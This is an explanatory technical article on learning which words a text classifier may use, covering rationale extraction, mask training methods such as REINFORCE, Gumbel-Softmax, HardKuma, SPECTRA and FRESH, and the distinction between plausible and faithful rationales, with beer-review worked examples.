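# Learning to Select Task-Relevant Words for Robust Text Classification: Rationale Extraction, Masking and Faithfulness

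## What does it mean to select the words a classifier may use?

Text classification assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "favourable" or "unfavourable" for a review. A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, and an ordinary one may use every word of the text. Some classifiers also learn which words to keep and which to mask or give less weight. Researchers hope that the kept words show readers what the prediction is based on, and that restricting a classifier to relevant words will reduce its mistakes on unfamiliar text.

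### What an ordinary classifier learns from

A classifier receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the token. Further layers combine these lists, so "good" is represented differently after "not" than alone, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each label.

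Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples. For a text $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Any word that lowers the average is useful to the model, whether the word is relevant to the task or only happened to occur with the label in the collected data.

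The difference matters mainly for out-of-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) defines this as test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Sometimes the subject and vocabulary have changed, as when a classifier trained on book reviews is applied to tweets. In other cases, a coincidence in the training data no longer holds. A feature that predicts the label in training but is irrelevant to the task is called a shortcut. Yang and colleagues give the example "Jonny's movies are great", where "great" expresses the sentiment. A classifier that relies on "Jonny" may misclassify the same praise of Cathy's movies.

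Even a rare shortcut can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in movie reviews, one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The planted names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Swapping the negative-review name into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.09% to 54.30%, and swapping the positive-review name into negative test reviews lowered it from 69.91% to 33.43%.

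Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a much more frequent shortcut in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Their classifier had to tell helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews, and they inserted a token before small words such as "the" and "of". The token matched the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. Ordinary training reached 81.4% accuracy on data of the same kind, hardly more than the token alone would give. When the researchers reversed the token's relationship to the label, accuracy dropped to 11.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. They trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, so a fully trained model might behave differently.

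### One beer review

Beer reviews make the problem easy to see without planting anything. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky collected about 1.59 million of them from the website BeerAdvocate in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Users of the site rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel separately, then give an overall score. The median review has 126 words, according to the dataset's page at SNAP, a Stanford data collection.

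Consider a shorter one, which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, reprint. The reviewer finds the beer "delicious", admires "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", notes that it has little carbonation, and likes the aroma, with its hint of caramel. The beer gets five stars for look and four for smell. The task is to predict the appearance rating from the text. To keep things simple, let that rating be either positive or negative; here it is positive. (Lei and colleagues predicted the star rating as a number and used squared error in place of cross-entropy.)

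A person would go straight to the phrase about colour. A full-text classifier, meaning an ordinary one that reads the whole review, can also use the words about smell and taste. People who like a beer's smell and taste tend to like its looks as well. McAuley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 across all pairs of ratings on the site. "Delicious" therefore predicts a good appearance rating, but for this task it is a shortcut that will lead to wrong predictions when a tasty beer looks unappealing. Lei and colleagues thought the correlation strong enough to confuse a model, and they selected a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which it was weaker.

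A model that selects its words has two parts. The selector reads the whole review and outputs a mask, a list with one number per token. In the plainest case the number is 1 for a token to keep and 0 for a token to drop. The kept tokens form the rationale, and the predictor turns the rationale into a label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, write this as

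$$Z = M \odot X = [M_1X_1, \dots, M_lX_l],$$

where $X$ is the text of $l$ tokens, $M$ the mask and $Z$ the rationale. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. (Many papers call the selector a generator, and in Lei and colleagues' paper the predictor goes by the name of encoder.)

For the review above, Lei and colleagues give the colour phrase as the rationale. It contains six of the review's roughly sixty words, so its sparsity, the share of tokens the selector keeps, is about 10%. They ask that a rationale be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. Even in this easy case, one could argue about where the rationale should end, because the remark about carbonation also concerns what the reviewer saw in the glass and is less flattering than the rest.

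### Three ways to select, and one that only looks like selecting

A soft gate reduces a word's influence without deleting it, by multiplying the token's embedding by a mask value between 0 and 1. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with the word "apple" and a mask value of 0.25. With a made-up embedding of (0.8, −0.4, 1.2), the result is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3). This vector is a quarter as long but points the same way, so it still represents an apple, with less influence on later computation. In the beer review, a selector might give "color" a value of 0.95 and "caramel" a value of 0.1. Soft gates are convenient because a small change in the mask produces a small change in the prediction, which the usual training procedure needs. However, the predictor still receives some information from every word whose gate is above zero.

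Select-then-predict models instead use a mask of zeros and ones, and the predictor receives only the rationale. If the selector passes along just the six words about colour, the predictor never sees "delicious". According to Liu and colleagues, one of the design's main attractions is the guarantee that text outside the rationale contributes nothing to the prediction. But this guarantee covers only the predictor's input. The selector reads the entire review before it chooses, which causes problems discussed later. All-or-nothing choices are also harder to learn than gradual ones.

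A third family of methods acts only during training. The training procedure masks certain tokens or penalises the classifier for relying on them, and the finished classifier reads every new text in full. The use of human highlights began with this family. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the persuasive phrases in movie reviews, and trained a classifier to be less certain of a review when those phrases were removed. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting took most of the annotators about twice as long as labelling alone, and in 2016 Lei and colleagues removed the need for highlighting by training a selector from the labels only.

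Researchers have nevertheless kept using human highlights as a training signal, with uneven success. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) used them to steer attention, the weights that set how much each token counts in a network. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) call the idea of learning from highlights intuitive but "elusive in practice", although they got consistent improvements after changing how the model used the highlights.

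This differs from attribution, which measures how much each word mattered to a classifier that has already been trained. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) surveys the main techniques. They include deleting a word and measuring how the output changes, computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's embedding, and fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier on texts close to the one being explained. Each technique gives every token a score, and none requires retraining the classifier. Applied to the beer review, attribution might show that the classifier relied mostly on "delicious", but it would not stop the classifier from using that word.

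A method that uses masks can be either selection or attribution, depending on whether the masks shape the classifier that people go on to use. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) search for the best mask for each text, with values between 0 and 1. Berman and colleagues train a separate network to produce masks. Both methods are attribution because they leave the classifier under study unchanged.

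### Plausible, faithful, robust

Two common claims about word selection are that the selected tokens are the real basis of the prediction and that selection makes a classifier more reliable on new domains and misleading inputs. These claims need separate tests.

The claim that a prediction is based on certain words is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that those words look like a convincing explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Researchers usually measure plausibility by overlap with human highlights, but good highlights can be hard to collect. When McAuley and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark which aspect each sentence of a beer review discussed, the answers matched the researchers' own in only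 about 30% of cases, not significantly better than random labelling. They then recruited two people who knew about beer, who agreed with each other almost perfectly. Even reliable human highlights can't establish faithfulness, because they don't show how the model reached its decision.

An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a full-text classifier rates our beer's appearance from the word "delicious" and the caramel aroma, while a second program, trained to imitate human highlights, marks "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Any reader would be satisfied with that highlight, yet deleting the phrase would barely change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same problem in written explanations, where a text generator learns from explanations that people wrote and nothing ties its output to the model's decision. They think this may be the worst case when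 a decision has consequences, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation.

A rationale can be faithful even if nobody would accept it as a reason. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, a review describes a murky, honey-coloured beer and is labelled positive for appearance. Their select-then-predict model chose a single full stop as the rationale, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". The rationale is faithful in the sense that the predictor received only the full stop, so its answer depended on it. The predictor can answer correctly this way if the selector passes on a full stop for positive reviews and leaves it out for negative ones, so that the predictor learns to treat the mark as a signal. The word "faithful" needs care here because the full stop explains what the predictor did but not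 why the selector chose it.

The design of a select-then-predict model therefore isn't enough to show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, and they point to attention, which had that reputation until experiments cast doubt on it. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Better faithfulness doesn't reliably bring better plausibility. Sun compared three kinds of highlight, and the kind that did best on most measures still showed a trade-off between one test of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

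Selecting words can make a classifier more robust because the predictor cannot use a misleading word it never receives. If a rationale leaves out "delicious", for example, that word about a beer's taste cannot affect the predicted appearance rating. But the selector learns from the same reviews as a full-text classifier, and usually from the same loss. In those reviews, "delicious" helps predict the appearance rating. Unless something else discourages it, training therefore rewards the selector for keeping the word just as it rewards a full-text classifier for using it.

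Faithfulness would not protect against that. In a select-then-predict model trained on the movie reviews with planted names, the selector might keep only the actor's name. The rationale would accurately show what the predictor used, but the model would fail when the name appeared in reviews with the opposite label. Conversely, a classifier that masks words only during training might handle such reviews well but offer no rationale.

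## How does a model learn which words to keep without being told?

Lei and colleagues trained their selector using only star ratings, so the error in the predicted rating is the only evidence of whether the selector chose well. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes this kind of training as a two-player game in which the predictor learns to label whatever rationale it receives, and the selector learns to supply rationales that lead to correct labels. Early in training, both have little to learn from, because the selector needs a competent predictor and the predictor needs sensible rationales. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem.

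### From a review to a cost

The selector of 2016 is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along. It reads the review forwards and backwards, so the summary at each word reflects the words on both sides. A final layer turns that summary into the probability of keeping the word. To get a mask, the training procedure tosses a biased coin for every token. In the simpler of two versions the tosses are independent:

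$$p(M \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(M_t \mid X).$$

Independent tosses handle phrases badly. If "ruby" and "red-amber" each have a keep-probability of 0.5, half of all masks will contain exactly one of them. The second version therefore tosses the coins from left to right and lets each outcome influence the next probability:

$$p(M \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(M_t \mid X, M_1, \dots, M_{t-1}).$$

A small extra recurrent layer tracks the selector's choices so far. Keeping "ruby" can then make it more likely to keep "red-amber", and it can avoid keeping the same word twice.

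The predictor reads the kept words and outputs a rating $\hat{y}$, with the stars rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lei and colleagues then compute a cost for the mask:

$$\text{cost}(M) = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t M_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |M_t - M_{t-1}|.$$

The squared error is the prediction loss. The next term counts the words kept. Without it, the selector could keep the whole review, leaving an ordinary full-text model. The last term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

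The six-word phrase about the ruby red-amber colour adds six kept words and two switches, one at each end. Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, the phrase adds a penalty of $0.0003 \times (6 + 2 \times 2) = 0.003$. Six isolated words in the middle of the review would involve twelve switches and add 0.009, a large penalty given that the mean squared error of their predictor on full reviews was only 0.0087.

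People prefer rationales that are continuous phrases. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to rate rationales that a model of this kind had selected from 100 movie reviews. Readability averaged 4.17 out of 5 when the words formed one continuous span, and 2.90 when they did not.

Training should minimise the expected cost, which is the cost averaged over all possible masks, weighted by how likely the selector is to draw each one. Computing this average directly is infeasible because a review in the dataset has about 145 tokens on average, which allows roughly $4 \times 10^{43}$ masks.

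For the predictor, a few sampled masks are enough. It reads each sampled rationale, and the ordinary gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter) follows from its error. The selector is harder to train because its probabilities affect the cost only through the coin tosses. Moving a keep-probability from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the sampled mask exactly as it was, so there is no slope to follow. Lei and colleagues get around this with an identity:

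$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(M)] = \sum_M \text{cost}(M)\, \nabla p(M \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(M)\, \nabla \log p(M \mid X)\big].$$

The identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$ turns the gradient of the expected loss into an average over masks that the selector draws, so a few draws can estimate it. The procedure, known as REINFORCE or the score-function estimator, draws a mask, measures its loss, and lowers the mask's probability in proportion to that loss. High-loss masks lose more probability than low-loss ones, so over many draws probability shifts toward the low-loss masks.

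### What the beer test measured

Lei and colleagues tested the selections on the 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discusses. Precision here is the share of kept words that lie in a sentence about the target aspect. The table gives precision in per cent. All methods kept about the same share of words, 13–14% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
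|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention baseline | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector with independent tosses | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector with sequential tosses | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The attention baseline reads the full review, learns a weight for every word, and uses the words with the highest weights as its rationale. Learning to select words clearly outperforms it on all three aspects. Selecting words sequentially instead of independently adds only about a point, although the sequential selector learned faster. Both selectors started with low precision, which rose only after several passes through the data.

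The figures measure overlap with annotated sentences, which is a generous test because a selector that kept "a" and "with" from the sentence about colour would score as well as one that kept "ruby". The researchers also trained on their less correlated subset of reviews, where comments on taste are a weaker clue to the appearance rating. High precision under those conditions shows that a selector can learn to find the right part of a review from star ratings alone, but it doesn't show that the selector would do so in ordinary reviews, where "delicious" is a better clue to appearance.

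A second experiment in the same paper, which had no human highlights to match, tested how well a model could find similar questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu, where question bodies often contain irrelevant detail. Full question bodies scored 53.0 on mean average precision, which is high when similar questions rank near the top. The sequential selector scored 54.6 with 12% of the words and 55.6 with 33%, while one version of the independent selector scored 52.6, slightly below the full text. Dropping most of the words therefore did little harm and sometimes helped a little. Question titles, which people write as short summaries, scored 60.0.

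### One gradient by hand

A single token is enough to show why REINFORCE is noisy. Suppose the token has a keep-probability of 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 if the selector keeps it and 0.8 if the selector drops it. The network controls the probability through a logit $a$, an unrestricted number with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, so that $p = 0.5$ when $a = 0$. The expected cost is $0.2p + 0.8(1-p)$. Since the slope of $p$ with respect to $a$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, the gradient is

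$$0.25 \times (0.2 - 0.8) = -0.15.$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises $a$. With a step size of 1, the keep-probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.54, as it should for a useful word.

REINFORCE estimates this number from draws that either keep or drop the token. The factor $\nabla \log p(M)$ equals $1 - p = 0.5$ when the draw keeps the token and $-p = -0.5$ when it drops it. A draw that keeps the token gives $0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.10$, and a draw that drops it gives $0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.40$. The average is the correct $-0.15$, but neither draw is close to it. When the draw keeps the token, which happens half the time, the estimate has the wrong sign, and the update makes a useful word less likely to be kept.

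Subtracting a typical cost, called a baseline, before multiplying can reduce the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, the two draws give $(0.2 - 0.5) \times 0.5 = -0.15$ and $(0.8 - 0.5) \times (-0.5) = -0.15$. In this example, the noise disappears and the average stays the same. Lei and colleagues mention such corrections as a way to make their training more stable.

The correction is perfect only because there is one token. In a review of 145 tokens, suppose that each of the other 144 is also a fair coin toss and changes the cost by 0.05. Together they make the cost vary by about 0.3 (one standard deviation), whether or not our token is kept. Even with the baseline, the estimate for our token becomes $-0.15$ with a standard deviation of 0.15, so roughly one draw in six has the wrong sign. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the gradient would take about 100 masks for this one review.

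In this example the variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) give the same rule for the estimator in general in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, while *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) says only that the growth is often linear. The problem persists in statistics, where *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) lists high variance as the drawback of an estimator that is correct on average and very widely applicable.

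Noisy gradients make models unpredictable. When Jain and colleagues trained Lei's model with five random seeds on single sentences from movie reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. In *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021), adding a baseline raised the average F1 on SST from 0.76 to 0.78 but lowered it on hotel reviews from 0.66 to 0.56.

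### Gumbel-Softmax: a coin toss with a slope

REINFORCE uses only the size of the loss and ignores how the loss would change if the predictor gave a word slightly more weight. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the alternatives, including the pathwise gradient, which does use that information. This method first draws random noise from a source that doesn't depend on the network, then computes the sample from the noise and the network's parameters. If that computation is smooth, the loss can be differentiated through the sample back to those parameters.

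Jang and colleagues made this possible for discrete choices. For a single keep-or-drop decision, their formula reduces to

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(a + g_1 - g_0)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g = -\log(-\log u),$$

where $a$ is the logit, each $g$ comes from its own random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Rounding $\tilde{M}$ to 0 or 1 would reproduce the original coin toss exactly. Left unrounded, it is a soft gate. If $a = 0$ and the two noise terms differ by 0.4, the gate is 0.52 at a temperature of 5, 0.60 at a temperature of 1, and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1.

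Suppose the loss for the earlier token falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2 as its mask value goes from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, every draw now gives a negative gradient, so no update makes the useful word less likely. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.04, but they are biased, averaging $-0.10$ when the true gradient is $-0.15$. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 brings the average back to about $-0.15$ but raises the standard deviation to 0.36, above the 0.25 of REINFORCE without a baseline. At low temperatures most draws land close to 0 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat, and the few that land on the steep part produce very large gradients. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Dai and Goebel still do this in 2026, lowering it from 5 to 0.1.

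A soft gate lets part of every word through, so select-then-predict models usually use the straight-through version. This version rounds the mask to zeros and ones, so the predictor receives only the selected words. However, it calculates the gradient as if the mask were still soft, so the gradient is for a slightly different function from the one the model computes.

Dai and Goebel combine this with a more direct way to control length. They penalise the squared distance between the number of words kept and a target:

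$$\Big(\sum_t M_t - l \cdot p_{\text{target}}\Big)^2.$$

For movie reviews cut or padded to 256 tokens, a 10% target means the selector should keep about 26 tokens. The penalty now applies to keeping too few as well as too many, whereas the 2016 penalty always favors dropping one more word.

Jang and colleagues tested their Gumbel-Softmax estimator on images, training a network with 200 binary units to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The loss was 72.0 with the score-function estimator, 58.5 with Gumbel-Softmax and 59.3 with its straight-through version. Results on text selection have been less favorable. In a comparison by Guerreiro and Martins, which kept the highest-scoring words at test time, the Gumbel-Softmax version of Lei's model did better than the REINFORCE version on hotel reviews (0.83 against 0.66) but worse on SST (0.70 against 0.76), longer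 movie reviews (0.74 against 0.84) and news topics (0.78 against 0.92). A less noisy gradient evidently doesn't guarantee a better selector, at least with the settings they used.

### HardKuma: exact zeros from a continuous draw

Gumbel-Softmax gives either a smooth mask that never quite reaches zero or a hard mask with an approximate gradient. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) introduces HardKuma, a probability distribution designed to give exact zeros and ones without approximating the gradient. HardKuma is based on the Kumaraswamy distribution and named after it.

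The selector outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, for every token, and these set the shape of the distribution. A mask value then takes three steps to compute from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = -0.1 + 1.2\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

The first step gives a value strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, the limits in the example that Bastings and colleagues plot. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $k = 0.036$ and $t = -0.057$, so the mask value is exactly 0. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a mask value of 0.575, and $u = 0.9$ gives exactly 1. With these settings, about 16% of draws give exactly 0 and about 21% give exactly 1.

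The predictor's error can flow back to the selector without REINFORCE because all three steps are ordinary functions of $a$ and $b$. HardKuma also makes the length penalty more precise than in Lei's procedure, which only counts the words kept in the masks it samples. The probability that a token's mask value is zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words is a sum that training can compute exactly.

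Bastings and colleagues use that sum to reach a chosen length, replacing the fixed weight $\lambda_1$ with one that adjusts during training. The weight rises when the selector keeps more text than the target and falls when it keeps less. A user can therefore set the target directly, at 13% of the text for example, instead of guessing which $\lambda_1$ will produce it. When they tried the same method on the coin-toss model, training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

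On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, while selecting 13%, 7% and 7% of the words. Lei's model, as reimplemented for the HardKuma paper, reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% with the same shares of words selected, so most of the gain is in palate. On a harder version of SST with five degrees of sentiment, HardKuma got 45.84% of the test sentences right while keeping about 40% of the text. The REINFORCE model got 42.22% right, and a full-text classifier got 47.4%.

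At test time, the HardKuma model gives each token whichever type of mask value is most likely: zero, one, or a fraction in between. Bastings and colleagues count every token with a value above zero as selected, so some words in a rationale may reach the predictor at reduced strength.

### An information bottleneck with a built-in length

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, kept Gumbel-Softmax for sampling, having found REINFORCE unstable, and changed the objective. They started from a principle called the information bottleneck. A good summary $Z$ of a text $X$ should carry as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the text. For masks over sentences, they derive this loss:

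$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[-\log q(y \mid M \odot X)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(M_j \mid X)\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the rationale. In the second, $\beta$ is the term's weight and $\pi$ is the sparsity prior, the probability of keeping a sentence. The researchers set $\pi$ before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

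If $\pi$ is 0.1, a sentence with a keep-probability of 0.1 adds nothing to the penalty, one at 0.9 adds 1.76, and one at 0.01 adds 0.07. The penalty is larger for confident choices in either direction, and much larger for keeping than for dropping. If the selector gave every sentence a probability of 0.1, the penalty would be zero, but the rationale would be a random tenth of the text. Only the cross-entropy favors some sentences over others, and keeping a sentence must reduce it by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

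The new information-bottleneck term controls length much better than a penalty that applies only when the model keeps more sentences than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was 20% of sentences. The model trained with the information-bottleneck term kept 22%, while the one trained with the penalty kept 4%. On MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset, the target was 25%, and the two models kept 26% and 11% respectively.

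Accuracy improved less. The score on movie reviews rose from 81.8 to 84.0, still well below the 91.0 of a full-text classifier. On BoolQ it rose from 63.7 to 65.2, compared with 65.6 for the full text. In all these tests, the finished model keeps the highest-ranked sentences up to the share $\pi$. Both versions therefore keep the same amount of text, so the gain must come from a better ranking and a better-trained predictor.

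### SPECTRA: no dice

All the methods so far draw random masks during training. In SPECTRA, Guerreiro and Martins remove the randomness and compute the mask as the solution of an optimisation problem. The selector gives each token a score $s_t$, and the mask maximises

$$\sum_t s_t M_t + r \sum_t M_t M_{t+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t M_t^2, \qquad 0 \le M_t \le 1, \quad \sum_t M_t \le B.$$

This is a simplified form. The term with $r$ is a bonus for keeping neighbouring words, which serves the same purpose as Lei's penalty on switches. $B$ is a budget, in practice a percentage of the text. The squared term makes the solution change gradually when the scores change, so gradients exist.

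Suppose the scores are 1.4 for "ruby", 0.6 for "red-amber", 0.2 for "pleasant" and −0.3 for "caramel". With no bonus and no budget, each mask value equals its score, cut off at 0 and 1, which gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A budget of one word lowers every score by the same amount, here 0.5, so that the mask values add up to 1. They become 0.9 for "ruby", 0.1 for "red-amber", and exactly 0 for the other two. The same review always gets the same mask, and the gradient is exact.

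In the example, a budget of one word let two words through, one of them with a mask value close to zero, because the budget limits the sum of the mask values rather than the number of words. SPECTRA sets many mask values to exactly zero, but some of the others fall between zero and one, so those words are only partly kept.

SPECTRA's advantage is mostly its consistency across training runs. Guerreiro and Martins trained each method with five random seeds. On longer movie reviews, SPECTRA's F1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.90, while the REINFORCE model's ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. They also compared the selected words with human highlights. On beer reviews, SPECTRA averaged 0.61 (0.56 to 0.68) and HardKuma averaged 0.37 (0.00 to 0.90). HardKuma's zero came from a failed run that selected no words, but its best run beat all of SPECTRA's. On hotel reviews, HardKuma had the higher average, 0.52 to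 0.37. Those highlights cover whole sentences, which favours any method that selects neighbouring words.

### FRESH: train the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the gradient problem by giving up joint training. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on the full texts and their labels. It then scores each token with an attribution technique. One option is the attention that BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, gives to each token when it summarises the text for classification. Another is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the token. The rationale is either the $k$ highest-scoring tokens or the span of length $k$ with the highest total score. Finally, FRESH trains a new classifier from scratch on the rationales alone, and that classifier makes the predictions.

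This method avoids random sampling and has no penalty weights to tune. Researchers set the rationale's length directly by choosing $k$. With Lei's model, they had to search for good penalty weights again each time they wanted a different length.

The attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because only the second one makes predictions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't readily explain why the method chose a particular rationale, or how the second classifier uses it to make a prediction.

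With 30% of each movie review, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.94, against 0.95 for the full text and 0.87 for Lei's model. On reports of medical trials, where the task is to decide what effect a treatment had, it reached 0.68 with 10% of the text, against 0.73 for the full text and 0.53 for Lei's model. On news topics, Lei's model scored slightly higher, 0.92 against 0.91. All of these scores come from BERT models, using the better way of forming rationales for each method.

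HardKuma performed poorly in the same experiments, with an F1 of about 0.60 on SST. Guerreiro and Martins got 0.80 from it on the same dataset. They tuned its settings carefully and used its own rule for choosing words at test time, while Jain and colleagues did no such tuning and forced its rationales to a fixed length. This 0.20 difference is larger than most gaps between methods in either paper, so rankings of these models are somewhat suspect.

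By separating the parts, FRESH also loses a benefit of joint training, which can use the predictor's errors to steer the selector away from unhelpful words. Its selection reflects what a full-text classifier relied on, so a shortcut such as "delicious" can pass to the second classifier.

### The methods side by side

Later robustness studies tested models from this group. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the information-bottleneck model and SPECTRA, and *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) tested HardKuma and FRESH.

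| Method | How the selector learns | What sets the length | What the finished predictor receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | REINFORCE on sampled masks | Penalty weights found by trial | Kept words only, at full strength | Very noisy gradients |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, as in Dai and Goebel | Approximate gradient through a soft copy of the mask | Squared distance from a target | Kept words only, at full strength | Biased gradient; sensitive to temperature |
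| HardKuma (Bastings and colleagues) | Gradient through a stretched and clipped random draw | Target share, with a self-adjusting weight | Kept words, some at partial strength | Needs careful tuning; occasional failed runs |
| Information bottleneck (Paranjape and colleagues) | Gumbel-Softmax | Sparsity prior $\pi$ | The top-ranked share $\pi$ of sentences | Needs a sensible $\pi$ in advance |
| SPECTRA (Guerreiro and Martins) | Exact gradient through an optimisation problem | Budget $B$ | Kept words, many at partial strength | The mask is not fully binary |
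| FRESH (Jain and colleagues) | Scores from a trained full-text classifier | Fixed $k$ | Kept words only, as a shorter text | No feedback from predictor to selector |

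## Does turning a word down with a soft gate remove it?

HardKuma and SPECTRA pass some words to the predictor at partial strength, and soft-gating methods can do this to every word. If $g_t$ is the gate for a token with embedding $x_t$, training in the simplest design minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid g_1x_1, \dots, g_lx_l) + \lambda \sum_t g_t.$$

The cross-entropy term tends to raise the gates on useful words, and the penalty pushes every gate down. But a word with a low gate can still affect the prediction. Even if "caramel" has a gate of 0.1, the beer's aroma may matter to the prediction, because later layers may restore the word to full strength and the vectors of other words may already contain its information.

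### Three ways to set the gates

Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, introduced VMASK, which learns one gate for each word in the vocabulary, so "good" has the same gate after "not" as anywhere else. During training, the model uses Gumbel-Softmax to randomly draw a 0 or 1 for each word, and either replaces the word's embedding with zeros or keeps it. After training, the classifier multiplies each embedding by the word's keep-probability instead of drawing at random.

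VMASK's penalty pushes the gates toward 0.5 rather than toward 0. It is the Kullback–Leibler term from the information bottleneck, with a prior of 0.5, so it adds 0.37 for a keep-probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. A word that makes no difference to the task settles near 0.5 and still reaches the classifier at about half strength. In a version trained on Yelp reviews, the ten most frequent words all had gates of about 0.5, while sentiment words such as "craveable" had gates above 0.8.

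The gates do rank words well. With two of the three network types that Chen and Ji tested, the two words with the highest gates were enough to reproduce about 80% of the model's own predictions, even on movie reviews averaging 268 words. Accuracy also improved slightly. BERT went from 91.80% to 93.04% on those reviews, but only from 92.25% to 92.26% on the two-label version of SST. The BERT models with gates were first fine-tuned without them, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

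DiffMask explains a classifier that already exists. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, replace a token's embedding with a blend

$$\hat{x}_t = g_t\,x_t + (1 - g_t)\,b,$$

where $b$ is a baseline vector that the method learns. They chose this over multiplying by zero because a vector of zeros may itself mean something to the network. Their penalty counts the gates that aren't exactly zero, so a gate of 0.01, which still leaks information, costs as much as a gate of 1. Like HardKuma, DiffMask draws gates from a distribution that can produce exact zeros. On a BERT sentiment classifier it masked 46.3% of the tokens, and the classifier's F1 went from 37.9% to 38.3%.

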